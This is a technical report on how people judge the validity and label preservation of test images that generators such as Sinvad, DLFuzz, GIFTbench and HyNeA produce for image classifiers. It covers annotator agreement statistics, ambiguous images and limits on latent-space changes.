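The percentages also depend on the denominator. Riccio and Tonella left out images that one assessor called valid and the other invalid, while Maryam and colleagues calculated validity as a share of all reported failures. For Sinvad's house-number images, leaving out the disputed images gives 67 of 74 valid, or about 90%, while counting all images would give 67 of 100 (own calculation). Readers who compare the two studies without accounting for this difference may conclude that generators got worse.

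Riccio and Tonella compared two generators using Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability, p, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if both generators had the same acceptance rate. They called a difference significant if p was below 0.05. On ImageNet, people accepted all 20 images from Feature Perturbations and 18 of 20 from DeepXplore. This gives p = 0.49, so the difference could easily be chance. They accepted only 6 of the 10 Sinvad images on which they agreed, which gives p = 0.008 when compared with Feature Perturbations (own calculations).

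The test suits small samples, but it treats the images as independent. They are not fully independent, because each person judged about ten images, and a careless or strict person affects all ten results. Comparing five generators also takes ten pairwise tests per dataset. If all five had the same rate, a threshold of 0.05 would produce up to one false difference for every two datasets, on average (own calculation). A tester ranking many generators should use a stricter threshold.

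### What people saw in the five generators' images

The table gives Riccio and Tonella's results. "Valid" is the share of images that both assessors called valid, out of those they agreed on, and "kept" is the share of the valid images that still had the seed label.

| Generator | MNIST valid | MNIST kept | SVHN valid | SVHN kept | ImageNet valid | ImageNet kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
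| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

Sinvad's results on house numbers show most clearly why measuring validity alone is not enough. People called 90% of its images valid, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed a 5. That is about six images out of 100 reported failures (own calculation). Sinvad searches a latent space, which tends to keep images plausible while the digit changes. Across the five generators, an average of 81% of the house-number images were valid. An average of 38% of the valid images kept their label, with a range from 9% to 79%.

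Ranking the generators by validity therefore gives the wrong order for a tester who wants readable 5s that the classifier got wrong. DeepXplore ranks fourth of five by validity on SVHN, but it produced about 41 valid images that still showed a 5, more than DLFuzz (35), Feature Perturbations (28), Sinvad (6) or DeepJanus (4) (own calculation).

People judged at least 96% of DLFuzz's faintly altered images valid on every dataset. DeepXplore's validity was lower on MNIST, in large part because its lighting effect can blank out an image.

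DLFuzz's 50% on SVHN is odd, because faint noise should not turn half of all 5s into other digits. Riccio and Tonella point out that the pixel-changing tools either set no limit or limit only each step, so many small changes can add up to a large one. Or people may have misread the original photographs, which are small, blurred and crowded with neighbouring digits. But DeepXplore altered the same kind of photograph more heavily and kept more labels (79%), which counts against this explanation. Including a few unaltered seeds in the survey would have shown whether people misread the originals.

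On ImageNet, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations both used BigGAN, a large GAN trained on photographs, so the difference between 60% and 100% validity probably comes from how they steer it. Feature Perturbations keeps the activity inside the network within the range seen during training, and Sinvad doesn't. Riccio and Tonella suggest that the lack of this restriction explains Sinvad's poor results on both ImageNet and SVHN. The restriction doesn't ensure that images keep their labels, though. On MNIST, Feature Perturbations produced almost only valid digits but changed the labels of nearly half of them.

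DeepJanus draws with pen strokes, which suit handwritten digits, and 93% of its valid MNIST images kept their label. It also reduced house-number photographs to black-and-white outlines. People often recognized these as house numbers but rarely saw a 5 in them.

In the slides for the study, Riccio and Tonella summarize the results as 88% valid images and 69% preserved labels. These figures match a plain average over the 14 combinations of generator and dataset, which gives 20 pizza images the same weight as 100 house-number images. Counting each image equally, about 540 of the 1,080 reported failures, or half, were valid and kept the seed label. About 280 were valid but had a different label, about 95 were invalid, and the assessors disagreed about the validity of the remaining 166 (own calculations).

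These rates don't transfer well to other studies. In the Mimicry study, people found a recognisable class in only 79% of Sinvad's MNIST images, compared with 100% in Riccio and Tonella's study. The two studies also rank Sinvad and DeepJanus in opposite order on SVHN. Riccio and Tonella's assessors judged 90% of Sinvad's images and 61% of DeepJanus's valid, while the Mimicry study reports 67% and 79%. The Mimicry study covered all ten digits, looked for images on the boundary between two classes, tested a different classifier and showed people only ten images per generator, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement. It did find the same weakness in label preservation, with people recognising the original digit in SVHN images at most 33% of the time for any of its three generators.

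## Handling disagreement between annotators

Riccio and Tonella's assessors disagreed about the validity of 166 images, 134 of which were house numbers (own calculation). Assessors can disagree because someone answered carelessly, because the question was unclear, or because the image allows two labels. Two answers per image are too few to tell which of these happened.

A careless annotator disagrees with others on all kinds of images, including the obvious ones used as attention checks, so the tester can identify and replace them. The number of careless annotators varies widely. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, had 2,571 people label small photographs and removed 14 who scored below 75% on obvious images. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, had 400 people label digits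 on a different platform and removed 154, using a 70% threshold. Without check images, they would have mistaken a lot of inattention for ambiguity in the images.

If the question put to annotators is unclear, their disagreements will concentrate on one type of image, such as house numbers with part of a neighbouring digit. Adding annotators won't fix this, but a clearer rule will help. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) describes raters who tested their scoring scheme on a small sample. On one criterion, they disagreed only about the boundary between levels 2 and 3, so they settled it before scoring the rest.

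If an image is ambiguous, attentive people with the same instructions split between the same labels, and collecting more answers only gives a more precise measure of the split. Wei and colleagues found that people took longer over images on which answers varied more (a rank correlation of 0.55), so slow answers are a simple warning sign of ambiguity.

### What discarding disputed images does

Sinvad's 60% validity on ImageNet is based on the 10 of its 20 images that the assessors agreed about, six of which they judged valid and four invalid. Depending on how many of the other ten are valid, the true share could be anywhere from 30% (6 of 20) to 80% (16 of 20). The table gives the same kind of range, also calculated for this report, for two generators on SVHN, where agreement ranged from 68% to 76% across the five generators.

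| Images | Both said valid | Both said invalid | Disputed | Reported validity | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinvad, ImageNet | 6 | 4 | 10 | 60% | 30–80% |
| Sinvad, SVHN | 67 | 7 | 26 | 90% | 67–93% |
| DeepJanus, SVHN | 46 | 30 | 24 | 61% | 46–70% |

The two SVHN ranges barely overlap, so Sinvad leads DeepJanus under almost any way of settling the disputed images. The ImageNet result depends more on how they are settled. Sinvad differed significantly from Feature Perturbations there (p = 0.008), but if all ten disputed images were valid, the comparison would be 16 of 20 against 20 of 20, with p = 0.11 (own calculation). These ranges also don't account for sampling error.

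The validity rates that Maryam and colleagues report are the lower end of such a range, because disputed images stay in the total but don't count as valid. For one diffusion generator, they report that 22 of 95 house numbers were valid. The other 73 include images that nobody recognised and images that one of two people recognised. Their results table doesn't separate these two groups, so a reader can't work out the upper end.

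Merabishvili and colleagues had their two assessors discuss each disagreement until they agreed. Discussion works well for an unclear question, because people discover that they were applying different rules. It works badly for an ambiguous image, because the more persuasive assessor decides the label and the published result no longer shows that there was any doubt.

Agreement on validity can also hide disagreement about the label. Riccio and Tonella counted two assessors as agreeing if both chose some digit, even if one chose 5 and the other 6. The definition of validity doesn't settle such cases, because each person may be confident of their label even though the image has no single correct one.

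### Measuring agreement

Two people who accept nearly every image will agree most of the time even if they never look at the screen. Cohen's kappa tries to correct for this. If P_o is the observed share of images on which two people agree, and P_e is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people each judge 100 images. Both accept 45, both reject 45, and each accepts five that the other rejects, so they agree on 90%. Each accepts half of the images, so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

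Now suppose that nearly all the images are valid. Both people accept 90, they again disagree on 10, and no image is rejected by both. They still agree on 90%, but each accepts 95% of the images, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Kappa is now about −0.05, which means they agree slightly less often than expected by chance.

Fleiss' kappa extends the correction for chance agreement to more than two people, and to surveys in which different people judge different images. It computes chance agreement from everyone's pooled answers. Riccio and Tonella don't report a kappa, but it can be calculated from their counts (all values except the agreement rates were calculated for this report).

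| Images | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz, MNIST | 99% | −0.01 | 0.99 |
| DeepJanus, SVHN | 76% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Sinvad, SVHN | 74% | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Sinvad, ImageNet | 50% | −0.01 | 0.01 |

Kappa is the same for DLFuzz's digits, on which people agreed almost perfectly, and for Sinvad's ImageNet pictures, on which they agreed no more often than if they had flipped coins. Kilem Gwet's AC1 statistic gives the two sets different values. For two possible answers, it replaces kappa's chance-agreement term with 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of all answers that are "valid". This term shrinks as the answers become one-sided, whereas kappa's approaches 1.

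*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) describes a dispute among statisticians over whether kappa's behaviour is a flaw. Gwet objects that kappa estimates chance agreement from all the answers, as if people had given them all at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that any measure will have trouble showing high reliability when the items are nearly all alike. Their reply has merit for validity surveys. In the example with a kappa of −0.05, the two people never rejected the same image, so there is no evidence that they can recognise an invalid one. A tester can check this by adding a few obviously invalid images.

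*Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) recommends always reporting kappa together with the percentage of agreement and a measure such as AC1. *RupeeBias* (2026) uses another alternative, prevalence-adjusted kappa, for a check in which people accepted nearly every item. With two possible answers, this equals 2P_o − 1, which is just the percentage of agreement (P_o) on a different scale. Publishing the three counts (both valid, both invalid, disputed) is most useful, because readers can calculate all of these statistics from them.

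Verbal labels for kappa need the same caution. On a widely used scale, values from 0.21 to 0.40 count as "fair", which includes the 0.336 that Weissl and colleagues report for HyNeA's survey. The scale does not account for how one-sided the answers were.

### How many people to ask

If people make mistakes independently, a majority vote is more reliable than one person. If each person misjudges validity with probability e, a majority of three is wrong when at least two of them are, which has probability 3e² − 2e³. For five people, the probability is 10e³(1 − e)² + 5e⁴(1 − e) + e⁵.

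| One person wrong | Majority of three wrong | Majority of five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |

Adding annotators to a majority vote improves accuracy a lot when people are usually right and only a little when they are close to guessing. If most people would misread an image in the same way, adding annotators makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

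A survey usually contains both easy and misleading images. Suppose people misjudge the easy 90% of images 5% of the time and the misleading 10% of images 60% of the time. One person is then wrong on 10.5% of the images. If errors were independent and equally likely on every image, a majority vote would reduce this to 3.1% with three people and 1.0% with five. Because the errors are concentrated on the same images, the figures are instead 7.1% and 6.9%. With very many people, the error rate would rise to 10%, since the majority would get every misleading image wrong.

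Annotators tend to confuse the same digits. Wei and colleagues tried to generate images that people would read as either of two digits. They succeeded more than 35% of the time for 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, but less than 3% of the time for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8. The independent-error formula is therefore probably too optimistic for a generator that turns 4s into 9s.

A third opinion adds little work if the tester asks for it only when the first two people disagree. For judging validity, this gives the same result as asking three people about every image, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. Riccio and Tonella would have needed 166 more answers on top of 2,160, or about 8% (own calculation), and would have kept every image. For truly ambiguous images, the third vote would still be close to random.

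### Images that allow two labels

*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) defines an image x as truly ambiguous if P(c | x) > 0 for more than one class c, where P(c | x) is the probability that x belongs to c according to a perfectly informed expert. An invalid image has a probability of 0 for every class. The definition doesn't depend on the model under test, so an image that is difficult for a classifier may still be clear to people.

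Distinguishing ambiguous images from clear ones matters because many generators search near a classifier's decision boundary, where its answer switches from one class to another. If ambiguous images lie between two classes, a good classifier's boundary should run through them, so failures there are weak evidence of a fault in the classifier. When a clear image falls on the wrong side of the boundary, the classifier has made a mistake, and adding such images to the training data should improve it.

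Ambiguous images are rare in ordinary test sets. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 MNIST test images on which a classifier was least certain and found only 18 that looked potentially ambiguous, so they built a generator, AmbiGuess, to make more. It uses autoencoders, which are closely related to VAEs. In a latent space containing all ten digits, a path from 0 to 7 might pass through the 4s. AmbiGuess avoids this by training each autoencoder on only two classes and pushing those classes into separate clusters, so that points in the gap tend to produce mixtures of the two. Another network estimates the probability of each class. For the test sets, Weiss and colleagues kept only images for which the two probabilities differed by at most 0.25.

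The generated datasets for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST each contain 20,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Classifiers trained on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous digits gave the more probable label to 53% of the ambiguous test digits, close to the 50% expected when two labels are equally good. For 95% of the ambiguous test digits, the classifier's top two labels were the intended pair. For Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 51% and 87%.

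Classifiers can learn which two classes AmbiGuess mixed, but that doesn't show that people see both. Classifiers trained only on ordinary digits gave the intended pair as their top two labels just 32% of the time. Weiss and colleagues looked through 300 images from each dataset themselves and judged only a few of the digits bad, such as an obvious 0 with a faint line inside that AmbiGuess had labelled as a mixture of 0 and 1. Many of the clothing images overlaid two items in a way that could never occur in a real photograph. The researchers left a proper experiment with people to future work.

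Wei and colleagues ran such an experiment on digits from a different generator. They steered a diffusion model towards images for which one classifier rated two digits about equally likely, or for which two classifiers gave different digits with high confidence. To filter out scribbles, they first asked people whether 20,000 such images showed a digit, and trained a network to predict the answers. In the main experiment, people named the digit in each of the remaining images. After exclusions, 246 people had given 116,715 answers about 19,943 images, about six per image. People's answers varied noticeably for more than half of the images.

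Some of this variation comes from differences between people rather than from the image. Wei and colleagues trained a classifier on everyone's answers and then adjusted it to each participant separately. The adjustment improved predictions for 241 of the 246 participants, by about five percentage points on average, which wouldn't happen if people differed only through random mistakes. The distribution of answers therefore depends partly on whom the tester recruits.

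Six answers are also too few to classify a single image. Wei and colleagues counted an image as successfully ambiguous if at least 80% of answers named the two intended digits and each digit received at least 10%. With six answers, one vote is enough to reach 10%. If each person had a 2% chance of choosing the second digit by mistake, about 11% of clear images would count as ambiguous (own calculation).

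Peterson and colleagues collected far more answers per image for their dataset, CIFAR-10H, which contains 511,400 answers about the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10, or 47 to 63 for each. Every participant labelled 200 photographs, with no time limit and the ten answer buttons in shuffled positions. Most of these photographs are clear. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) computed an uncertainty score from the answers and found that it was below 0.1 for more than 80% of the images. But as classifiers became more accurate, the images they still got wrong tended to be ones that people were less certain about. Ambiguous images are therefore likely to make up a growing share of reported failures as models improve, even before a generator alters anything.

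A model's uncertainty is an unreliable substitute for people's answers. On Wei and colleagues' digits, the uncertainty of one classifier trained on ordinary MNIST was almost unrelated to the variation in people's answers (rank correlation 0.08). Training on people's answers raised the correlation to 0.74. The first correlation is probably low partly because all the images had been chosen to confuse classifiers.

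Checks for unusual images don't solve the problem either. Weiss and colleagues tested 16 programs that try to flag inputs a model may get wrong, measuring how often each would rank a problematic image above an ordinary one, with 0.5 being chance. A check based on the spread of the classifier's confidences scored 0.97 for ambiguous digits but only 0.79 for invalid images. An autoencoder that flags images it can't rebuild scored 0.62 for ambiguous digits and 1.00 for invalid images. The classifiers had trained on similar ambiguous digits, which probably raised the first check's score and made the second one's task harder. Still, a tester who wants to catch both ambiguous and invalid images will need more than one check.

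### What to do with an ambiguous image

Suppose a generator alters an image of a 4, and 60% of people read the result as a 4 and 40% as a 9. The tester can exclude the image, accept either label, or compare the model's confidence in each label with the share of people who chose it.

Excluding an image that assessors label differently is simple and prevents arguments about the correct label. But if the model returns 7 for an image that hardly anyone sees as a 7, exclusion discards a real failure. Accepting any plausible label keeps that failure, and an answer of 9 no longer counts as a failure if enough assessors saw a 9. This is usually the better rule for counting failures, provided that the tester decides in advance how many votes make a label plausible. With only two assessors, one mistaken vote would be enough to make a wrong answer count as correct.

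Neither rule considers how confident the model was. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a scan that doesn't contain enough information to show whether a patient has cancer. The useful output is then a probability, which doctor and patient can weigh when deciding on further tests. Peterson and colleagues measure this with the cross-entropy between people's answers and the model's confidences:

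$$-\sum_c p_{\text{people}}(c)\,\log p_{\text{model}}(c)$$

Lower scores are better. On the example image, a model that assigns confidence 0.98 to 4 and 0.02 to 9 scores about 1.58, while one that assigns 0.6 and 0.4 scores about 0.67. Both models predict 4, so they would look the same in a plain failure count. The lowest possible score on this image is 0.67 rather than zero because people disagree about the label. A tester comparing scores across images should therefore subtract each image's minimum from its score.

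Scoring against the spread of answers requires many answers per image. If people are evenly split, an estimate from six answers has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, and one from 51 answers has a standard error of about 7. Getting 51 answers per image would require about 55,000 answers for all 1,080 of Riccio and Tonella's images, but about 8,500 for only the 166 disputed ones (own calculations).

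## Choosing a generator and limiting how far it changes an image

Choosing a generator that spoils fewer images saves money, because assessors spend time on every spoiled image. Testers can rarely tell from published results which generator that is, because most studies pair their own generative model with their own search and classifier. Maryam and colleagues presented a benchmark that varies only the generative model at the ICST software-testing conference in April 2025. It runs one genetic search on a VAE, a GAN and Stable Diffusion, across five tasks: MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, and the teddy bear and pizza classes of ImageNet. In a later paper, *GIFTbench*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues described the software as a tool, and other researchers now call the method GIFTbench.

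For each of the 15 combinations of task and model, Maryam and colleagues drew 100 starting points, kept those that the classifier labelled correctly, and ran a search from each. Two people judged each reported failure, and 364 people took part in total. The team tried two starting step sizes for the search, a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the range of the latent values. The table shows the results for the larger step. Each cell gives the number of reported failures, then how many of them were valid, then how many of the valid ones kept the seed label.

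| Task | VAE | GAN | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 → 73 → 36 | 96 → 67 → 42 | 87 → 35 → 12 |
| SVHN | 66 → 26 → 8 | 83 → 30 → 15 | 95 → 22 → 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 → 12 → 4 | 69 → 22 → 5 | 87 → 54 → 37 |
| Teddy bear | 14 → 14 → 9 | 85 → 71 → 23 | 87 → 82 → 46 |
| Pizza | 25 → 20 → 15 | 99 → 86 → 44 | 73 → 73 → 63 |

Every image in the last group is a genuine failure, meaning that it is valid and keeps its label. On MNIST, about a third of the VAE's reported failures are genuine. For Stable Diffusion, only 4 of 95 reported failures are genuine on house numbers, compared with 63 of 73 on pizzas. Over all 15 combinations, 363 of 1,104 reported failures, or 33%, are genuine (own calculation). The number of reported failures doesn't help in choosing a model, since Stable Diffusion has the most reported failures on house numbers but the fewest usable images.

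Maryam and colleagues' validity rates can't be compared directly with Riccio and Tonella's, because only Maryam and colleagues keep disputed images in the total. For example, 73 of the VAE's 99 digits were valid, compared with 100% for Sinvad, which also uses a VAE. If the assessors disagreed about all the other 26 digits, Riccio and Tonella's method would exclude them and give the VAE 100% too (own calculation).

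### Why no model is best everywhere

The VAE's main problem with photographs is that it has to compress and rebuild a real picture before the search can begin. The classifier recognised only 14 of 100 rebuilt teddy bears and 25 of 100 rebuilt pizzas. *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2024) measured how much accuracy falls on rebuilt images, using a classifier for ten ImageNet classes. That classifier's accuracy was 67.4% on small original photographs, 59.5% on copies rebuilt by a large, complex VAE, and 32.6% on copies rebuilt by a simple one.

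Rebuilding an image can even change its label. In one example, VAEs with very few latent dimensions turned an oddly written 7 into a 3, a 4 or a 9. The benchmark should catch most such cases, since it drops any seed that the classifier gets wrong.

A GAN or diffusion model doesn't need a starting photograph, because it generates the seed from random numbers and a class label or prompt. Stable Diffusion still did badly on digits. Maryam and colleagues suggest that small images with little variation give the diffusion process too little information. That can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-10 images are the same size as the SVHN digits, and Stable Diffusion was by far the best model on CIFAR-10. A more likely reason is that a small change of shape can turn one digit into another, while a ship has to change a great deal to become a frog.

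The paper's text reports that diffusion preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but its counts are 37 for diffusion and 5 for the GAN, a ratio of about seven. The 32 is probably the difference between the two counts, reported as a ratio.

Computing time also matters when choosing a generator. At the average time per image that Maryam and colleagues report, the VAE generates the images for one MNIST search in about 0.4 seconds, and Stable Diffusion takes about 11 minutes. For all the searches together, the VAE takes 42 seconds to produce 36 usable images, while Stable Diffusion takes over 15 hours to produce 12 (own calculations). A long run can be worthwhile for photographs, and the diffusion model is also quick to set up. Fine-tuning it for the ImageNet classes took half an hour, while training the GAN took 15 days.

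### Why larger steps did not always reduce validity

With larger steps, the share of valid images fell in eight of the 15 combinations and rose in the other seven (own calculation). Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence of harm from larger steps across the models. They suggest that the GAN's class label and the diffusion model's prompt keep the image in its class, and that a limit on the latent values keeps it realistic.

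The starting step is also a poor measure of how far an image ends up from its seed. The search doubles the step whenever it gets stuck, and a search that starts with small steps usually runs longer. On teddy bears, the GAN needed 98 rounds on average with the smaller step and 26 with the larger one. The two settings also don't cover the same seeds. On MNIST, the VAE's validity rose from 50% to 74%, but the first figure comes from four images and the second from 99.

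The larger step clearly did harm in one case. On house numbers, Stable Diffusion produced 15 usable images among 66 reported failures with the smaller step, but only 4 among 95 with the larger one (p < 0.001 by Fisher's exact test, own calculation). Across all tasks and models, the smaller step gave 271 usable images out of 715, and the larger one 363 out of 1,104. Assessors would look at about 2.6 images for each usable one with the smaller step and 3.0 with the larger (own calculations). The smaller step therefore suits a tester who has few assessors, but the larger one is better if computing time is the main limit.

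### Latent searches tend to find ambiguous images

Kang and colleagues tested whether Sinvad's latent space matches human perception. They took 100 seeds each from MNIST and EMNIST, a similar collection of handwritten letters. For each seed, Sinvad searched for the closest misclassified image in latent space. Two standard pixel attacks then altered the same seed until the classifier gave about equal scores to the seed's class and the class it had wrongly assigned to Sinvad's image. About 300 people per dataset rated from 1 to 5 how much each image resembled each of the two classes.

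The team computed a confusion score as 5 minus the difference between the two ratings. An image rated 5 for one class and 1 for the other scores 1, and an image with equal ratings scores 5. Sinvad's image was the most confusing of the four in its set (the seed, Sinvad's image and the two attack images) in 55% of the digit sets and 58% of the letter sets.

Equal ratings could also mean that the image was a scribble, so the team checked the sum of the two ratings. The sum averaged 6.12 for Sinvad's digits and 6.24 for the unaltered ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Noise should score close to 2. But the sum doesn't measure whether people could name the digit, since a clear 7 rated 5 and 1 gets the same total as an image halfway between two digits rated 3 and 3.

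Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that Sinvad searches among realistic images, and the result supports that. But it is a drawback when counting genuine failures, because the latent search often had to make the image ambiguous to people too in order to fool the classifier. The pixel attacks more often left the seed digit readable, with some noise on it.

Mimicry searches for such images using StyleGAN, a GAN that converts its random numbers into an intermediate latent vector and uses that vector to control each layer of the network that produces the image. Mimicry generates a seed image and checks which class the classifier ranks second. It then generates a latent vector for that class and searches for a mixture of the two vectors near the point where the classifier changes its answer. Each step towards the second class makes the seed label less certain, which is acceptable for studying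 the boundary but makes the method a poor way to collect clear failures.

### HyNeA trains a small change for each image

HyNeA, by Weissl and colleagues, replaces the random search with training. For an ImageNet class, a diffusion model first generates a picture from random noise, and HyNeA checks that the classifier recognises the intended class. It then copies parts of the diffusion model into an auxiliary network and leaves the original unchanged. The layers connecting the two start with all weights at zero, so the auxiliary network has no effect at first.

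The auxiliary network receives the classifier's output as its input. HyNeA generates the picture again and computes a loss, which is a number that training tries to reduce. If X₀ is the first picture, X the current one, f(X) the classifier's output and t a chosen wrong class, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert X - X_0 \rVert_2 + \mathrm{CE}(f(X),\,t)$$

The first term of the loss is the pixel distance from the first picture. The second, the cross-entropy, is small when the classifier gives the wrong class a high probability. HyNeA backpropagates the loss through all the denoising steps to compute how each weight of the auxiliary network affects it, then adjusts the weights slightly. It repeats this until the classifier's prediction changes, then trains a new auxiliary network for the next picture.

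This takes far fewer queries to the classifier than a search. On ImageNet, HyNeA used about 17 to 25 per image, compared with roughly 280 to 700 for GIFTbench and 2,500 for Mimicry. But HyNeA needs access to the classifier's internal computations, while GIFTbench needs only its confidences. HyNeA's loss also doesn't refer to the correct label. Only the pixel distance discourages HyNeA from changing the object, and it doesn't guarantee that the object stays the same.

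Weissl and colleagues therefore asked people whether the original class was still present in the ImageNet pictures, and how realistic the pictures looked.

| Generator | Label preservation | Realism (0 to 1) | "Unsure" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 0.787 | 0.750 | 2.5% |
| GIFTbench (diffusion) | 0.463 | 0.438 | 7.5% |
| Mimicry | 0.287 | 0.388 | 7.5% |

HyNeA's lead over Mimicry is large, and both generators covered the same ten classes. However, the team modified Mimicry for this test, replacing its search objectives with HyNeA's loss to make the comparison fairer.

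The comparison with GIFTbench is much weaker. Its score rests on only four images, a pizza and a teddy bear in each of the survey's two batches, which had 11 and 9 valid responses. In the benchmark itself, 68% of the diffusion model's reported failures for these two classes kept their label at the larger step (own calculation), compared with 46% in the survey. The classifiers and questions also differed, so it's hard to say how much of that gap is chance. Agreement between survey respondents was modest (kappa 0.336), and the survey question was leading.

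HyNeA has a similar step-size problem with its learning rate, which sets how much each adjustment changes the auxiliary network. High rates finish quickly but visibly damage the image. Very low rates could take up to 20 minutes per test image, and the results looked little better. Across the settings, people's realism ratings closely followed FID (rank correlation 0.82), an automatic score of how closely a set of images resembles a set of real ones. The team then used FID to choose the learning rate for faces and driving scenes, although FID doesn't check whether images keep their labels.

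For the driving scenes, HyNeA changes the picture until an object detector misidentifies road objects or loses confidence in them. The study didn't have people judge these scenes, so it doesn't establish that the objects were still recognisable. The examples Weissl and colleagues show look intact, but there are too few to estimate how often the objects stay recognisable.

### Limits on the latent vector

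The simplest limit is clamping, which keeps latent values between the lowest and highest recorded in training. Maryam and colleagues say clamping proved essential for validity in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. Feature Perturbations' lead over Sinvad on ImageNet also suggests that clamping helps, although the two tools differ in other ways too.

Clamping prevents failures caused by extreme latent values, but not those caused by unusual combinations of values within the limits. The benchmark's GAN for MNIST has 100 latent numbers. If they come from a standard normal distribution, nearly every training vector has a length close to 10. With limits of −4 and 4, a vector with all 100 numbers at a limit passes the clamp, even though its length is 40 (own calculation) and nothing like it occurred in training. A density term in the search score addresses this more directly by penalising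 images unlike the training data.

Truncation pulls the whole vector towards the average. If w is the latent vector and w̄ the average one, the generator uses

$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w-\bar w), \qquad 0 < \psi \le 1$$

With ψ = 1 the vector doesn't change, and with ψ = 0.6 it keeps 60% of its distance from the average. Merabishvili and colleagues applied this to a Mimicry-style generator. For each setting, the table shows how many of 25 images their two assessors accepted as examples of the source class. The last column shows the average perceptual distance between accepted MNIST images, and a higher value means the images are more varied.

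| ψ | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | MNIST diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11 | 23 | 13 | 0.194 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 24 | 13 | 0.224 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 25 | 16 | 0.215 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 25 | 15 | 0.190 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 24 | 17 | 0.152 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 25 | 16 | 0.143 |

Truncation probably helps on MNIST. The rise from 11 to 20 gives p = 0.02 (own calculation), but this overstates the evidence because 20 is the best result from several settings. The study recommends a value around 0.6, but 25 images are too few to tell 0.6 from 0.5. On Fashion-MNIST, there was almost nothing left to improve.

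Truncation loses the unusual examples in each class, such as odd handwriting or a strange pose, so a model that fails only on such inputs will look better than it is. The MNIST diversity figures show this loss at 0.6 and 0.5.

Merabishvili and colleagues also tried lowering ψ separately for each seed, only as far as necessary. On MNIST, this adaptive version needed about 11 seeds per accepted image, compared with 23 at a fixed ψ of 0.6 (own calculation). An automatic screen examines the seeds and people see only the 25 final images, so this saves computing time, although the researchers describe it as saving human effort. The assessors accepted 15 of the 25 images, compared with 20 at a fixed 0.6, so the adaptive version wasted more of their time. However, its accepted digits were more varied (0.252).

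Another variant adjusts only truncation, lowering ψ until the classifier's answer changes. Assessors accepted 19 of 25 images on MNIST, all 25 on Fashion-MNIST and 16 of 25 on CIFAR-10. This variant is an attractive place to start because it has few settings to tune and doesn't deliberately push the image towards another class by mixing in a second one.

For a diffusion model, a tester can also set the guidance scale. At each denoising step, Stable Diffusion estimates the noise once with the prompt and once without it, then multiplies the difference by the scale. A high value makes the image follow the prompt closely but reduces variety and sometimes quality. A value of 1 gives the prompt no extra weight.

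Maryam and colleagues used a guidance scale of 3.5 to generate seeds and 1.4 during the search, again based on preliminary experiments. They say this promotes variety among the seeds and keeps images close to their label during the search, but by their own description of the scale, those values should do the opposite. Raising the scale during the search is worth trying, though the benchmark has no results for other values. Stronger guidance should prevent some failures in which the prompted object has nearly disappeared, but also some genuine failures on atypical examples. Even with a prompt, images can lose their label. The house-number prompts named the digit, but at the larger step only 4 of the 22 valid images still showed it.

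### Changing one feature at a time

A generator can also restrict what it changes instead of how much. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents Detect, which edits single features of a StyleGAN image. Its StyleGAN has 9,088 channels, numbers that each tend to control one visual feature, such as eyebrow height or the presence of glasses. Detect first estimates which channels most affect the classifier's output, then changes these one at a time.

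For each channel with a strong effect, Detect gives a vision-language model (an AI model that takes both images and text) the original image, the edited image and a map of the difference. The model checks whether the edit changed something that matters to the task. If the task is to detect glasses, a different eyebrow shape doesn't matter, so the image keeps its seed label. If the glasses changed, Detect searches for an image near the classifier's boundary and uses the vision-language model to relabel it. Detect therefore doesn't assume, as most generators do, that an edited image always keeps its seed label.

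The method found differences between two glasses classifiers that their test accuracy did not show. The classifiers were 99.70% and 99.17% accurate on test photographs, but irrelevant features were involved in 86 of the 415 edited images that strongly affected the first and 113 of the 168 that strongly affected the second. These counts include images that only changed the classifier's confidence, so they aren't counts of reported failures.

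Editing single features also changes the picture less. On a structural similarity scale where 1 means identical, Detect's images for the glasses task averaged 0.73 and Mimicry's 0.42. For a dog-breed classifier, a simpler version of Detect scored 0.82 and Mimicry 0.16. These scores don't measure validity. The 69 participants answered 1,069 questions, but Chen and colleagues used their answers to check the vision-language model's judgements, not to estimate how many images were valid.

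The simpler version skips the relevance check because the team doubts that a general vision-language model can reliably tell dog breeds apart. A tester therefore has to assume that the labels on those images are still correct. The channels aren't fully separate, so adding glasses may slightly change the shading or the eyebrows.

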